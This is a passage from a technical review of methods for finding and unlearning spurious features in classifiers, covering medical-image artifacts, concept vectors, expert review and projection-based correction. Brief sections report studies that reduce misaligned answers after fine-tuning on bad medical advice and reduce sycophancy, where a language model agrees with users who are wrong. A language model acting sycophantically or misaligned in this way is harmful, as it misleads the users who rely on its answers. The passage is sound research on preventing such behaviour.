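| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |

GRASP has the best combination of scores, and longer training didn't bring the problem back as it did with the labelled direction. The results on two other datasets, both with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, are less clear. When the model was fine-tuned on 7,049 conversations with bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%. Removing GRASP's direction from the activations during fine-tuning, as CAFT does, reduced them only to 1.3%, but the model followed the style of the training data more closely,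 scoring 2.85 out of 5 compared with 2.28 for GRASP.

The third dataset contains 3,407 Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, compared with a rise to 0.397 with GRASP. Fine-tuning also lowered the quality of the financial advice, from 1.69 out of 5 in the original model to 0.77 without GRASP and 0.99 with it.

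GRASP is suited to cases where most of the samples share a feature, because that feature produces the largest pattern. Outlier searches struggle in these cases. But the researchers chose datasets where they expected the shared feature to produce the largest pattern. In an ordinary dataset, the largest pattern could be the task itself, and every correction has a largest pattern even when nothing is wrong. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the pattern before removing it, which brings back some of the human judgement that the method avoids.

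### Flagging individual training samples

Developers can also use a direction to score training samples and remove those with the highest scores. Fel and colleagues tried this with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. The language model OLMo 3 becomes more sycophantic when it trains on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. The researchers measured this by asking the model factual questions, telling it that its answer was wrong, and counting how often it changed the answer.

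A language model that judged the training pairs found sycophantic replies in fewer than 1% of them, and more among the rejected replies than the preferred ones. Removing 30,000 pairs with the help of a sycophancy direction reduced the behaviour only slightly. The signal seems to come from small differences spread across the whole dataset. A reviewer can confirm that a flagged image contains a ruler, but could read every pair flagged for sycophancy and find nothing wrong with most of them. Fel and colleagues got better results by leaving the data unchanged and penalising the model during training for relying on the sycophancy direction.

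## How experts decide which concepts to unlearn

Every search method produces candidates, such as a cluster of heatmaps, a slice or a direction in a layer's activations, and someone then has to decide which ones the model should stop using. Pahde and colleagues leave that decision to people because a small, separate cluster may also reflect a clinically valid but rarely needed way of recognising a condition.

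Ideally, developers and domain experts review the candidate concepts together. A dermatologist knows what ink on the skin means, but only a developer is likely to know that the blue strips around an aeroplane come from padding.

### Why the data can't settle the question

A better algorithm can't simply replace the expert, because inputs and labels alone do not, in general, reveal which predictive features are spurious. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove this in *ZIN*, assuming that the data come from several environments, such as different hospitals. The real features directly cause the label, so their link to it is the same in every environment, while a spurious feature's link can vary.

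Their example has two features, which could be the shape and colour of a handwritten digit. In the combined data, the shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and the colour 85%. The table shows two ways a pair of equally large environments could produce these figures.

| Agreement with the label | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| If shape is the real feature: shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
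| If shape is the real feature: colour | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| If colour is the real feature: shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| If colour is the real feature: colour | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The combined data are identical whichever feature is real, so more samples would not help. For instance, both features agree with the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of samples in either case. But if someone has recorded the environment of each sample, the real feature is the one that agrees with the label in the same percentage of samples in both environments.

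According to the general theorem, for any dataset of this kind, a different process in which some of the spurious features are real could have produced the same data. Lin and colleagues also trained models on both versions of the digits and measured their accuracy on test data where the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Shape is real | Colour is real |
|---|---|---|
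| Ordinary training | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL, which infers the environments | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM, which receives the true environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) was the only method that worked on both versions. It looks for features whose link to the label is the same across training environments. EIIL starts from an ordinarily trained model and assumes that the model relies on the spurious feature. Such a model relies on colour, because colour is more predictive, so the assumption is right when shape is the real feature. When colour is the real feature, the assumption is wrong and EIIL discards the feature it should have kept. Just Train Twice makes a similar assumption.

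Other information about how the data arose, such as the date or place of each photograph, can substitute for recorded environments. ZIN uses this information to find the division of the data for which classifiers fitted separately to each part most outperform a single shared classifier. A large improvement suggests that the shared classifier relies on a correlation that varies between the parts. ZIN would miss a ruler that accompanies melanoma equally often at every time and place in the dataset.

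A later paper with several of the same authors, Tan, Lin and colleagues' *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (2023), seeks a guarantee without recorded environments. The theorem allows this if the method makes additional assumptions, but inputs and labels alone can't confirm that those assumptions hold. A dermatologist can supply the missing knowledge, such as the fact that a band-aid does not make a mole benign.

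### What a reviewer sees

Depending on the search method, a reviewer may get example images, heatmaps, typical patches or a short text description. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) presents ViRelAy, a free web application that combines several of these for reviewing heatmap clusters.

The reviewer chooses a class and sees a two-dimensional map with one point per image, coloured by cluster. A plot beside the map shows the eigenvalues. The reviewer can select points to see their images, the heatmaps, or the heatmaps laid over greyscale copies. The reviewer can also switch between maps and clusterings, and send a colleague a link to a selection.

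Anders and colleagues show this with the horse pictures that have a copyright tag. The map for birds is a single uniform cloud, while the map for horses has several small groups at the bottom, each with a different copyright notice. In one group, the overlaid heatmaps show that parts of the horse counted against the class "horse".

The researchers already knew about the notices, so this demonstrates the tool but does not measure how well people find artifacts with it. ViRelAy also focuses more on explanations than on the model's performance, so a reviewer would have to measure separately how often the notices cause mistakes.

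### Questions that decide a case

A reviewer's judgement of a feature is separate from whether the model uses it. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) say that an explanation has causal validity if changing the highlighted region changes the prediction, and causability if it helps a pathologist reach a clinically meaningful understanding. A heatmap that highlights the edge of a microscope slide may correctly show what the model uses and still make no medical sense, as one would expect of a shortcut.

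Once a test has shown that the model uses a feature, experts can ask four questions to decide what to do about it. Is the feature part of the task? Would its link to the class hold where people will use the model? Is it valid evidence for another class or task? Can developers remove its influence without losing real signal?

| Feature | Part of the task? | Would the link hold in use? | Valid elsewhere? | Safe to remove? |
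|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band-aid near a benign mole | No | Unlikely | Unlikely | Usually, unless it covers the lesion |
| Skin marker near a melanoma | No | Only where doctors mark lesions before photographing them | Possibly, for finding lesions a doctor has already examined | Harder, because ink may cross the lesion |
| Pacemaker on an X-ray of an enlarged heart | No, the task is to judge the heart's size | Partly, since patients with heart disease are more likely to need one | Yes, for reporting implanted devices | Probably, but only for this class |
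| Chinese characters on a carton | No | Unlikely | Yes, for guessing where a photograph comes from | Usually, if they cover nothing important |

The band-aid is the easiest concept to decide on, and ignoring it is clearly harmful. When Kuhn and colleagues added band-aids to photographs of malignant lesions, an ordinarily trained vision transformer recognised only 51.7% of the lesions as malignant.

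The skin marker is a harder case because it has medical meaning. A surgeon may have drawn the mark because the lesion already looked suspicious. A model that relies on it could do well in that surgeon's clinic, but it would mostly be repeating her opinion, and it would lack this clue when a patient photographs an unmarked mole at home. A model meant to give a second opinion should therefore unlearn the marker.

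Experts should specify a class as well as a feature when they judge a concept, because a concept such as a pacemaker can be an artifact for one class and valid for another. For these cases, Pahde and colleagues suggest computing the bias score from relevance instead of activations. Relevance depends on the class the model is predicting, so a pacemaker could count as an artifact for "enlarged heart" without becoming one for "implanted device".

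Kuhn and colleagues point out that Chinese characters may also be spurious for one task, such as naming objects, but essential for another, such as predicting a location. They therefore want a person to supervise the choice of shortcut cluster, even though their method can make it automatically.

The last question matters because unlearning an entangled artifact can also weaken valid features, an effect Pahde and colleagues call collateral damage. An expert may agree that a feature is spurious but still advise against unlearning it until developers have a cleaner representation of it.

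### Possible verdicts

Reviewers have four main options: keep the feature, unlearn it, correct the labels or collect more data. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes an audit of five melanoma classifiers that provides examples of most of these options.

One of the classifiers, a smartphone app called Scanoma, mistook a benign lesion for a melanoma because of its dark colour and irregular pigment pattern. The dermatologists on the research team said they would have ordered a biopsy for the same reasons. The prediction was wrong, but the features are legitimate, so the model should keep using them.

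The colour balance of the photograph also influenced many of the classifiers. DeGrave and colleagues consider this influence almost certainly undesirable, since colour balance probably reflects differences in cameras, lighting or processing, which makes it a good candidate for unlearning.

Another classifier, ModelDerm, treated darker pigment as a sign that a lesion was benign in dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying device. ModelDerm was not trained on images of this kind. Pigment is relevant to the diagnosis, so the model should not unlearn it. The model needs suitable training images to learn whether darker pigment suggests a benign or malignant lesion.

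A cluster of mislabeled samples needs corrected labels, and a cluster showing a rare but valid form of a disease needs more examples, just as single samples of either kind would.

For some features, it is hard to decide whether a model should unlearn them. Brown spots on the surrounding skin may indicate age or sun exposure, which is a risk factor for melanoma, but no established diagnostic guideline uses them. A developer might keep them in a tool that estimates a patient's risk but remove them from one that judges the lesion itself. In the audit, brown spots pushed some classifiers towards "benign" and others towards "malignant", so at least some had probably learned a quirk of their training data.

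### How often people find the right pattern

Reviewers have to recognise a feature before they can judge it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this step in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* with 15 computer science students with machine learning experience. The study used a model that detected objects in everyday photographs, and covered aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli.

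Each participant saw twelve sets of 20 photographs, with the model's mistakes outlined in red. Some sets came from Domino and some from PlaneSpot, another method that clusters images using the model's errors. The rest were random selections of mistakes. For each set, participants described a group of images on which they thought the model did badly, and marked the photographs that matched the description.

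The researchers then looked for new photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that kind of object. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 51% of those 136 were correct.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fitted, out of 20 |
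|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino had a statistically significant advantage over random mistakes. Its sets looked no more coherent than PlaneSpot's, and coherence was generally a poor guide to whether a description was correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on Domino or PlaneSpot.

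Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the methods look for mistakes. Suppose a model detects 70% of giraffes, whether or not they are behind a fence. In 200 photographs of giraffes behind fences, it misses 60, which is more than enough to fill a set of 20. A reviewer would see a fence and a mistake in every photograph and blame the fence. The reviewer could test this explanation by measuring accuracy on other photographs of giraffes behind fences, including those the method left out.

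People could make the same mistake about rulers in a slice of misclassified moles. However, participants in the study only had to say where the model did badly, not whether a feature was spurious, and they needed no medical knowledge to judge everyday photographs.

### Choosing between written descriptions

Kuhn and colleagues gave people an easier task. Three language models each read descriptions of typical patches from a suspicious cluster and named a possible shortcut in one sentence. Fifty participants read a description of the dataset and chose the sentence they thought most likely to describe a shortcut. They were right 91.2% of the time on average. Random guessing would have been right 51.3% of the time, because often more than one of the three sentences was correct.

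The score is encouraging because the participants saw no images and needed no previous knowledge of the datasets. Kuhn and colleagues regard it as a lower bound for experts, who would also see the patches. But a real review is harder in other ways. The researchers had checked that the correct feature was always among the options, and all the sentences came from clusters that the automatic rule had selected. Participants never had to say that a cluster contained no shortcut, or to notice an unknown artifact unprompted, as participants did in the study by Adebayo and colleagues.

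These figures also don't measure how often someone would mistake a valid feature for a shortcut. A study could measure this by including clusters that represent real signs of disease and offering "no shortcut" as an answer.

### Language models as first reviewers

The three language models in this study also acted somewhat like reviewers, and they produced false alarms. When given descriptions from clusters without the artifact, they often still suggested a shortcut. One suggested that the image model might be relying on the presence of skin in the skin photographs, and another suggested a repeated pattern of bones in the knee X-rays.

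The prompt probably contributed to this. According to their supplement, Kuhn and colleagues told the models that the user was searching for potential shortcuts and asked for the most significant one, without offering the option of finding none. The quoted prompt also doesn't name the classification task, which anyone would need to know to judge whether bones are a shortcut.

On CelebA, the largest of the three models listed beards, long hair, smiles, lipstick and neckties together. A reviewer would still have to decide which of these are spurious for the task, since a smile is the correct evidence in a dataset about smiling but may be spurious in one about hair colour.

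Johnson and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which automatic descriptions of slices were often nonsensical. The models in the shortcut study are also well behind current ones. Better models should describe images more accurately, but they need the same information about the task and intended use as a person does. For example, Fel and colleagues' prompts named the disease and let the model clear a feature by giving it a low score.

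A sensible approach is to have a language model describe and rank the candidate concepts, and an expert decide which ones to unlearn. The expert should also check some of the low-ranked candidates, because otherwise nobody would notice the artifacts the model missed.

### Asking about an edited image

Experts can also judge a model's behaviour from counterfactuals, which are images edited to change the model's prediction, instead of interpreting heatmaps or clusters. For example, a generative model might alter a photograph that a classifier labels "melanoma" until the classifier labels it "benign". An expert then judges whether the edited photograph still shows a melanoma.

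If the lesion still looks malignant to the expert after the edit, the edit changed something that matters to the classifier but not to the diagnosis, such as a ruler. If the lesion now looks benign to the expert too, the edit probably changed real evidence. The question suits doctors because they make similar judgements at work. Counterfactual knowledge distillation uses the expert's answer for each image in retraining. It is the only correction method in Delzer and Bender's comparison that does not need group labels.

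The audit of melanoma classifiers used a generative model to make two edited versions of each photograph, one that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. Two dermatologists independently examined the pairs, thousands of images in all, in random order and without knowing which version was which. They said which image looked more like a melanoma, then listed the differences in their own words.

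The most common difference was darker pigment in the lesion, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs. They noticed a pinker background in up to 42% of pairs, depending on the classifier. To check this, DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colours of 20,260 photographs. Pinker images made the classifier DeepDerm lean towards "benign" and Scanoma towards "malignant", as the dermatologists' observations had suggested. The audit therefore found a real artifact that covers the whole image, a kind of artifact that heatmaps tend to miss.

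The researchers also measured how well each classifier agreed with the dermatologists, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − q) / (1 − q)

Here *p* is the share of pairs on which the two agree and *q* is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 40% of pairs when chance would give 50%, kappa is −0.2. Most classifiers agreed with the dermatologists more often than not, but ModelDerm had negative kappa values on dermoscopic images. Scanoma agreed with them most, although other classifiers were more accurate. Agreement with an expert therefore checks a model's reasoning but can't replace a test of its accuracy.

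A counterfactual edit may change several things at once, and then the developer can't tell from a single answer which of them mattered. DeGrave and colleagues reduced this problem by training the generative model to change only what affected the prediction. Even so, darker skin around the lesion often made the classifiers more likely to predict "malignant", and it was impossible to tell from the images whether the cause was skin tone, lighting or camera settings.

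The images also have to look real. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that eye doctors and AI experts found its edited images realistic in an odd-one-out test. Realism doesn't guarantee that the images help with an audit, and *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) still leaves to future work whether clinicians find its images useful for audits.

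### Disagreement, fatigue and the wish to see a pattern

Reviewers often interpret the same images differently. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, three people described each of the 40 sets from Domino and PlaneSpot. All three gave the same description for 25% of the sets, two agreed for 45%, and all three differed for 30%. One reviewer's description is therefore a hypothesis to test. Several reviewers can make use of their differences by working independently at first and then discussing which descriptions to check.

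People also find patterns where there may be none. The participants wrote descriptions even for the random sets of mistakes, and these fitted almost nine of the 20 photographs on average. Once someone suspects that a model fails on images with rulers, a tool that retrieves more misclassified images with rulers will only strengthen the suspicion. Johnson and colleagues propose that tools should also retrieve counterexamples, such as images with rulers that the model gets right. Several participants had asked for something similar so they could test their descriptions on more photographs.

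Experts can also miss patterns that a classifier uses. DeGrave and colleagues let the dermatologists describe any difference they noticed instead of choosing from a list, but acknowledge that human biases could still hide patterns specific to AI. For example, a faint texture may change a prediction considerably without a doctor noticing it or having a word for it. The audit hid the classifier's answer from the dermatologists, which at least kept them from looking for reasons to agree with it.

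Long reviews can also tire reviewers. Johnson and colleagues showed only 20 photographs per set to avoid overloading people, but participants still needed 30 to 55 minutes for twelve sets, including the instructions. At that rate, 100 sets would take one person roughly four to eight hours. Short sessions and a different random order for each reviewer would keep fatigue from always affecting the same candidates. Repeating a few cases later would show whether a reviewer's standards had drifted.

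## Turning a few found samples into artifact labels

When experts decide that a model should unlearn an artifact, developers may have only a few confirmed examples, such as the images in one cluster. Most unlearning methods need labels showing which other samples have the artifact. Of the four methods in Delzer and Bender's comparison that rely on such labels, one needs them for every training and validation sample, and the other three need them for a representative subset.

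Poor labels can also do harm. On Follicles, one of the methods raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with the true labels but lowered it to 68.8% with labels from SpRAy. Another method did slightly better with SpRAy's labels. To get better labels without checking every image, developers can turn the confirmed examples into a concept vector, use it to score the whole dataset and inspect the highest-scoring samples.

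### Two ways to compute a concept vector

Both ways start with the activations of samples that have the artifact and samples that don't. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets and uses its weight vector, which is the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary. The classifier is usually a support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest gap on either side.

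Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose a pattern vector instead:

h = cov(a, t) / var(t)

Here *a* is a sample's list of activations, and *t* is 1 if the sample has the artifact and 0 if it doesn't. The classifier predicts *t* from the activations, whereas the pattern vector comes from predicting each activation from *t*. Each entry of that vector is the average change in one activation when the artifact is present.

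For a yes-or-no label, the pattern vector is the difference between the two group means. Suppose a share *p* of the samples has the artifact, with mean activations m₁, and the rest have mean activations m₀. The mean of *a* × *t* is pm₁ and the overall mean of *a* is pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀, so

cov(a, t) = pm₁ − p(pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀) = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

The variance of *t* is p(1 − p), which cancels and leaves h = m₁ − m₀. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) describes a fast variant that runs from the mean of all samples to the mean of those with the concept. This vector points in the same direction as h but is shorter.

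For example, suppose a layer has two units. Samples with the artifact have average activations of (3, 1) and clean samples have (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), and dividing by its length gives the unit vector (1, 0). A new sample with activations (2.8, 0.5) has a bias score of 1 × 2.8 + 0 × 0.5 = 2.8. Samples with the artifact have an average score of 3 and clean samples have an average of 1, so the new sample probably has the artifact.

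### Why the pattern vector resists noise

Noise here includes anything that changes the activations independently of the artifact, such as lighting or an unrelated concept. It averages out in both group means, so with enough samples it doesn't affect the pattern vector. A classifier has to separate individual samples, so its weights also depend on the noise.

Suppose lighting adds the same random amount, with variance 0.5, to both activations in the example, and each activation also has separate noise with variance 0.1. The best linear classifier then weights the two activations in the ratio 1 to −0.83, because subtracting the second cancels most of the lighting. The second activation is a suppressor variable, like the plain wall that helps a network subtract a watermark. The pattern vector stays at (1, 0), the direction in which the artifact moves the activations, but the classifier's vector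 points 40° away from it.

The classifier's tilted vector is nevertheless better for finding the artifact. If the noise is normally distributed, scores along it separate the two groups with an AUC above 0.999, compared with 0.97 for scores along (1, 0).

*Navigating Neural Space* reports the same trade-off in trained networks. The researchers inserted a timestamp into skin photographs and brightened hand X-rays to measure the true direction by comparing each image's activations with and without the artifact. They also used synthetic pictures of birds. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, the pattern vectors were closer to the true direction, but the support vector machines separated the samples better. Pahde and colleagues therefore use support vector machines to find samples in their 2025 study and recommend pattern vectors for unlearning, where the exact direction matters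 more.

### Why the samples should come from one class

If the artifact correlates with a class, a vector computed from the whole dataset will partly represent the class. In the 490/10/10/490 example, 98% of the samples with the artifact belong to class B, and 2% of those without it do. The difference between the means therefore contains 96% of the difference between the classes.

Suppose the artifact shifts the activations by (2, 0) and class B differs from class A by (0, 4). The vector is then (2, 3.84), which points more towards class B than towards the artifact. If a clean class A image has activations of (1, 1), adding the artifact gives (3, 1) and a score of 9.8. A clean class B image at (1, 5) scores 21.2, so a reviewer would see it before the class A image with the artifact.

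Delzer and Bender avoid this by computing the vector from samples of a single class, so that it doesn't include the difference between classes. The class must contain samples with and without the artifact, and both sets should be representative of the class. If melanomas photographed with a ruler also tend to be larger than other melanomas, the vector will still partly represent size.

### The labelling loop

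Pahde and colleagues describe an iterative method. Developers first label the samples from the search as having the artifact and treat all the others as clean. They compute a concept vector from these labels and rank the supposedly clean samples by bias score. A person inspects a fixed number of the top-ranked samples and corrects the labels of those that contain the artifact. The developers then recompute the vector with the corrected labels and repeat the ranking and inspection until the labels stop changing.

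Treating unchecked samples as clean does relatively little damage. Suppose 200 of 10,000 images contain a ruler and the search found 20 of them. The other 180 make up only 1.8% of the supposedly clean images. If they resemble the 20 known ones, they make the pattern vector 1.8% shorter without changing its direction. Having only 20 examples is a bigger problem, because their average includes a lot of chance variation. With 180 examples, this random error would be a third as large.

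When a reviewer rejects a candidate, its label stays "clean", so it can return to the top of the list in the next round. If every candidate on the list is a false alarm, no labels change and the loop stops, even if more rulers are just below the cut-off. Developers should therefore record which images someone has checked and leave them out of later rounds.

### How well the scores find artifacts

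Pahde and colleagues tested the ranking on images they had not used to compute the vectors. They first max-pooled the activations, as they had done with the relevance scores for clustering. They compared each vector with the single unit in the same layer that did best on labelled validation images.

The table shows average precision for a ResNet50. Each cell gives the result for the concept vector first and the best unit second.

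| Artifact | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band-aid | 1.00 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 1.00 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 0.86 |
| Ruler | 0.87 / 0.24 | 0.90 / 0.52 | 0.92 / 0.70 | 0.88 / 0.65 |
| Microscope circle (inserted) | 0.92 / 0.17 | 0.91 / 0.29 | 0.86 / 0.26 | 0.91 / 0.54 |
| Timestamp (inserted) | 0.87 / 0.82 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.96 / 0.83 | 0.94 / 0.88 |
| Pacemaker | 0.26 / 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.22 | 0.83 / 0.20 | 0.77 / 0.95 |
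| Extra brightness (inserted) | 1.00 / 0.73 | 1.00 / 0.59 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.90 |

Reviewers could not recognise the brightness artifact from the images that most activated individual units, but with labelled examples, a concept vector ranked the brightened X-rays almost perfectly in every block.

Concept vectors had higher average precision than single units in 50 of 54 comparisons across the ResNet50, a VGG16 and a vision transformer, with one tie. The exceptions included the pacemaker in the last block of the ResNet50, where a single unit scored 0.95 and the vector 0.77, and the timestamp in the last convolutional layer of the VGG16, where the unit scored 0.83 and the vector 0.43. The timestamp vector still had an AUC of 0.98. When an artifact is rare, AUC can be high even if many of the top-ranked samples are false alarms.

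The choice of layer mattered most for the pacemaker. In VGG16, the vector's average precision was 0.16 in the fourth convolutional layer and 0.87 in the tenth. In the vision transformer, tested only at its last layer, it was 0.47.

These results show how well a vector can rank samples when labels are available to train it, but not how many starting examples the loop needs or how much each round improves the labels. The inserted artifacts may also be easier to find than real ones because they vary less.

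This ranking also led Pahde and colleagues to rulers and pacemakers that annotators had missed, and to a photograph with barely visible ink from a skin marker. These images scored in around the top 1% of those without the label. Among the images without an inserted circle or timestamp, the high scorers contained similar artifacts that were already in the original data. Checking the top 1% of ISIC2019 would mean looking at about 250 photographs instead of 25,331.

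### Locating the artifact in the image

The same vector can show where the artifact is in an image. The bias score is the sum of each unit's activation times its entry in the vector. Pahde and colleagues use these products as the starting relevance and pass them back to the pixels with layer-wise relevance propagation. In the two-unit example, the new sample starts with relevance (2.8, 0). The resulting heatmap shows which pixels contribute to the ruler's bias score, rather than to the melanoma prediction as in an ordinary heatmap.

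The researchers turn the heatmap into a mask with Otsu's method, which chooses the threshold that best divides the pixels into a bright and a dark group. They then compare the result with the true region by measuring the share of relevance inside that region and the intersection over union, which is the area the two masks share divided by the total area they cover. The table shows both measures for the ResNet50.

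| Block | Timestamp, relevance inside | Timestamp, overlap | Microscope circle, relevance inside | Microscope circle, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

The overlap is low for the microscope circle because the networks responded mainly to its border, while the true mask covers the whole black area. If the true region has 10,000 pixels and the computed mask marks 1,500 of them and nothing else, the overlap is only 0.15. But some relevance also fell outside the true region, so the focus on the border may not fully explain the low overlap.

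A mask of the border may correctly show what the network detects, but it would be a poor guide for painting out the artifact. Masks work better for compact objects such as band-aids, which developers can cut out and paste onto other photographs for an insertion test.

The best layer for finding samples with an artifact may not be the best for locating the artifact within them. In the VGG16, the fourth convolutional layer ranked images with timestamps best, with an average precision of 0.85, but its masks had an overlap of only 0.26. The tenth layer had a lower average precision of 0.74 but a higher overlap of 0.60.

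### Where the loop breaks

The loop depends heavily on the starting set. In a search for opaque watermarks among people who weren't smiling, only six of the 30 images SpRAy selected were correct. Images in a cluster usually have something in common, so the 24 wrong ones can turn the pattern vector toward another feature, whereas random images would shorten it without systematically changing its direction. Suppose the watermark shifts the activations by (2, 0) and the 24 wrong images share a feature that shifts them by (0, 2). The vector becomes (0.4, 1.6), which is 76° away from the watermark's direction, and the next round will mostly retrieve images with the other feature. Checking all 30 images before computing the first vector would prevent this.

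Entangled concepts can produce false matches in the loop even when every starting label is correct. *ICON decomposition* (2026) gives an example from CelebA, where beards and neckties both appear almost only in pictures of men. Their concept vectors point in nearly the same direction, and using the necktie vector to edit generated pictures also adds facial hair. A search for neckties could therefore rank bearded men without ties highly. A reviewer can reject these images, but doing so takes time, and the images may push real examples below the cut-off.

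*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) separates correlated concept vectors after computing them. Developers can do this only for concepts they have already identified. *ICON decomposition* argues that such corrections treat individual symptoms, because analysing one concept at a time can't isolate that concept's contribution from those of everything correlated with it.

An unsuitable layer can make entanglement worse or fail to represent the artifact clearly. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that vectors for the same concept in different layers can lead to conflicting conclusions, and that a vector can depend on where the concept appears in the image. Max-pooling reduces this dependence on position. However, no layer is guaranteed to separate the artifact with a straight boundary. Developers can set aside some confirmed examples and choose the layer that ranks them highest, but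 the choice will be unreliable with only a few examples.

The loop can also miss versions of the artifact that were absent from the first examples. Suppose the original rulers shift the average activations from (1, 1) to (3, 1), but another type shifts them to (1, 3). With the vector (1, 0), the new type has an average score of 1, the same as clean images. More rounds won't help unless some images of the new type score highly by chance. Real versions may be similar enough for one vector to detect several, since the vectors for inserted artifacts also detected natural ones. But when Pahde and colleagues clustered the melanoma images, a different kind of black circle formed its own cluster, so starting with examples from every relevant cluster is safer.

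Developers should also check a random sample of the remaining images, including those with low scores. If 300 random images contain no rulers, the true share with rulers is probably below 1%, at 95% confidence. If 9,800 images remain, up to 98 of them could still contain rulers.

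## Unlearning a concept and checking the result

Once experts decide that a model should stop using an artifact, developers can change the data, the activations, the training objective or the last layer. These methods need different kinds of labels, so the available labels often determine which methods a developer can use.

| Method | What it changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Removing samples | Training data | A list of the training samples with the artifact |
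| Dictionary cleaning | Input | A list of the dictionary elements that make up the artifact |
| P-ClArC | Activations | Artifact labels for a representative subset |
| RR-ClArC | Training objective | Artifact labels for a representative subset |
| Right for the Right Reasons | Training objective | A mask of the artifact in each image |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Last layer | Class and artifact labels for a balanced subset |
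| Group DRO | Weight of each group in training | Class and artifact labels for all training and validation samples |
| CFKD | Training data | An expert's verdict on each edited image |

### Changing the data

The simplest correction is to delete every sample with the artifact and retrain the model. Anders and colleagues object that this also discards the useful features in those samples, which is especially harmful when data are scarce, and that retraining a large model can be very expensive. In the 490/10/10/490 example, deleting the images with the artifact would leave 490 images of class A and 10 of class B. Balancing the four groups instead would leave 10 images in each, or 40 of the original 1,000.

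Cleaning the images keeps all the samples. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, describe a method called DictXAI that writes each image as a sum of simple elements from a dictionary, such as short strokes at different angles. For an image *x* and elements dⱼ, it finds the coefficients αⱼ that minimise

½‖Σⱼ αⱼdⱼ − x‖² + λ Σⱼ |αⱼ|

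The first term makes the sum resemble the image, and the second pushes most coefficients to zero. The method keeps whatever the elements don't reproduce as a remainder, so the complete sum equals the original image and the model's output doesn't change. One way to measure an element's relevance is to subtract it from the image and see how far the output falls. If subtracting an element that forms part of a copyright tag lowers the score for "horse" from 3 to 1, that element has a relevance of 2.

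Developers can then remove the tag's elements from the input. According to Schnake and colleagues, this blocks the shortcut at its source and prevents it from re-emerging through other circuits in the model. The method doesn't require group labels, but someone has to recognise which elements belong to the artifact. Removing a stroke that forms part of a letter may also remove part of a fence, and any part of the tag that the elements don't capture still reaches the model. How much of the input they capture depends on the dictionary. On handwritten digits, 800 elements learned from the data left a mean squared error of 0.017, while about 10,000 elements defined by a formula left 0.032.

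Kuhn and colleagues also change the input, masking image patches that resemble the distinctive patches of the shortcut cluster. They then retrain the last layer of their vision transformer. The method uses no group labels, and they report significant gains in both worst-group and average accuracy on several datasets. Masking hides whatever lies under the artifact, so it suits a bandage beside a mole better than ink across one.

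### Projecting the concept out of the activations

Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC), which Anders and colleagues introduced, adds a layer that gives every sample the same amount of the artifact concept. If *v* is the concept vector, scaled to length 1, *a* is a sample's activations and *z* is the average activations of clean samples, the new activations are

a′ = (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz

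where *I* is the identity matrix. The first part removes the component of *a* along the concept vector, and the second replaces it with the clean average. In the two-unit example from the labelling step, *v* is (1, 0) and *z* is (1, 1). The new sample at (2.8, 0.5), which probably contains the artifact, moves to (1, 0.5). Its first activation is now typical of a clean image and its second is unchanged. The layer treats all samples alike, so a clean image at (0.7, 1.2) also moves, to (1, 1.2).

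If the artifact occurs in only one class, the model may need no further training, because it already classifies clean samples of both classes correctly. In Delzer and Bender's datasets, the spurious feature occurs in both classes, so they continued training the layers after the projection. The earlier layers have to stay fixed, because otherwise the network could learn to represent the artifact along a different direction, which the projection would not remove.

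A related version, augmentative ClArC, sets *z* to the average of the samples that have the artifact. In the example, it moves the new sample to (3, 0.5) and a clean sample at (1, 1) to (3, 1). Every image then appears to have the artifact, so the model would tend to assign them all to the suspect class. The model therefore needs further training to learn to ignore a signal that no longer varies.

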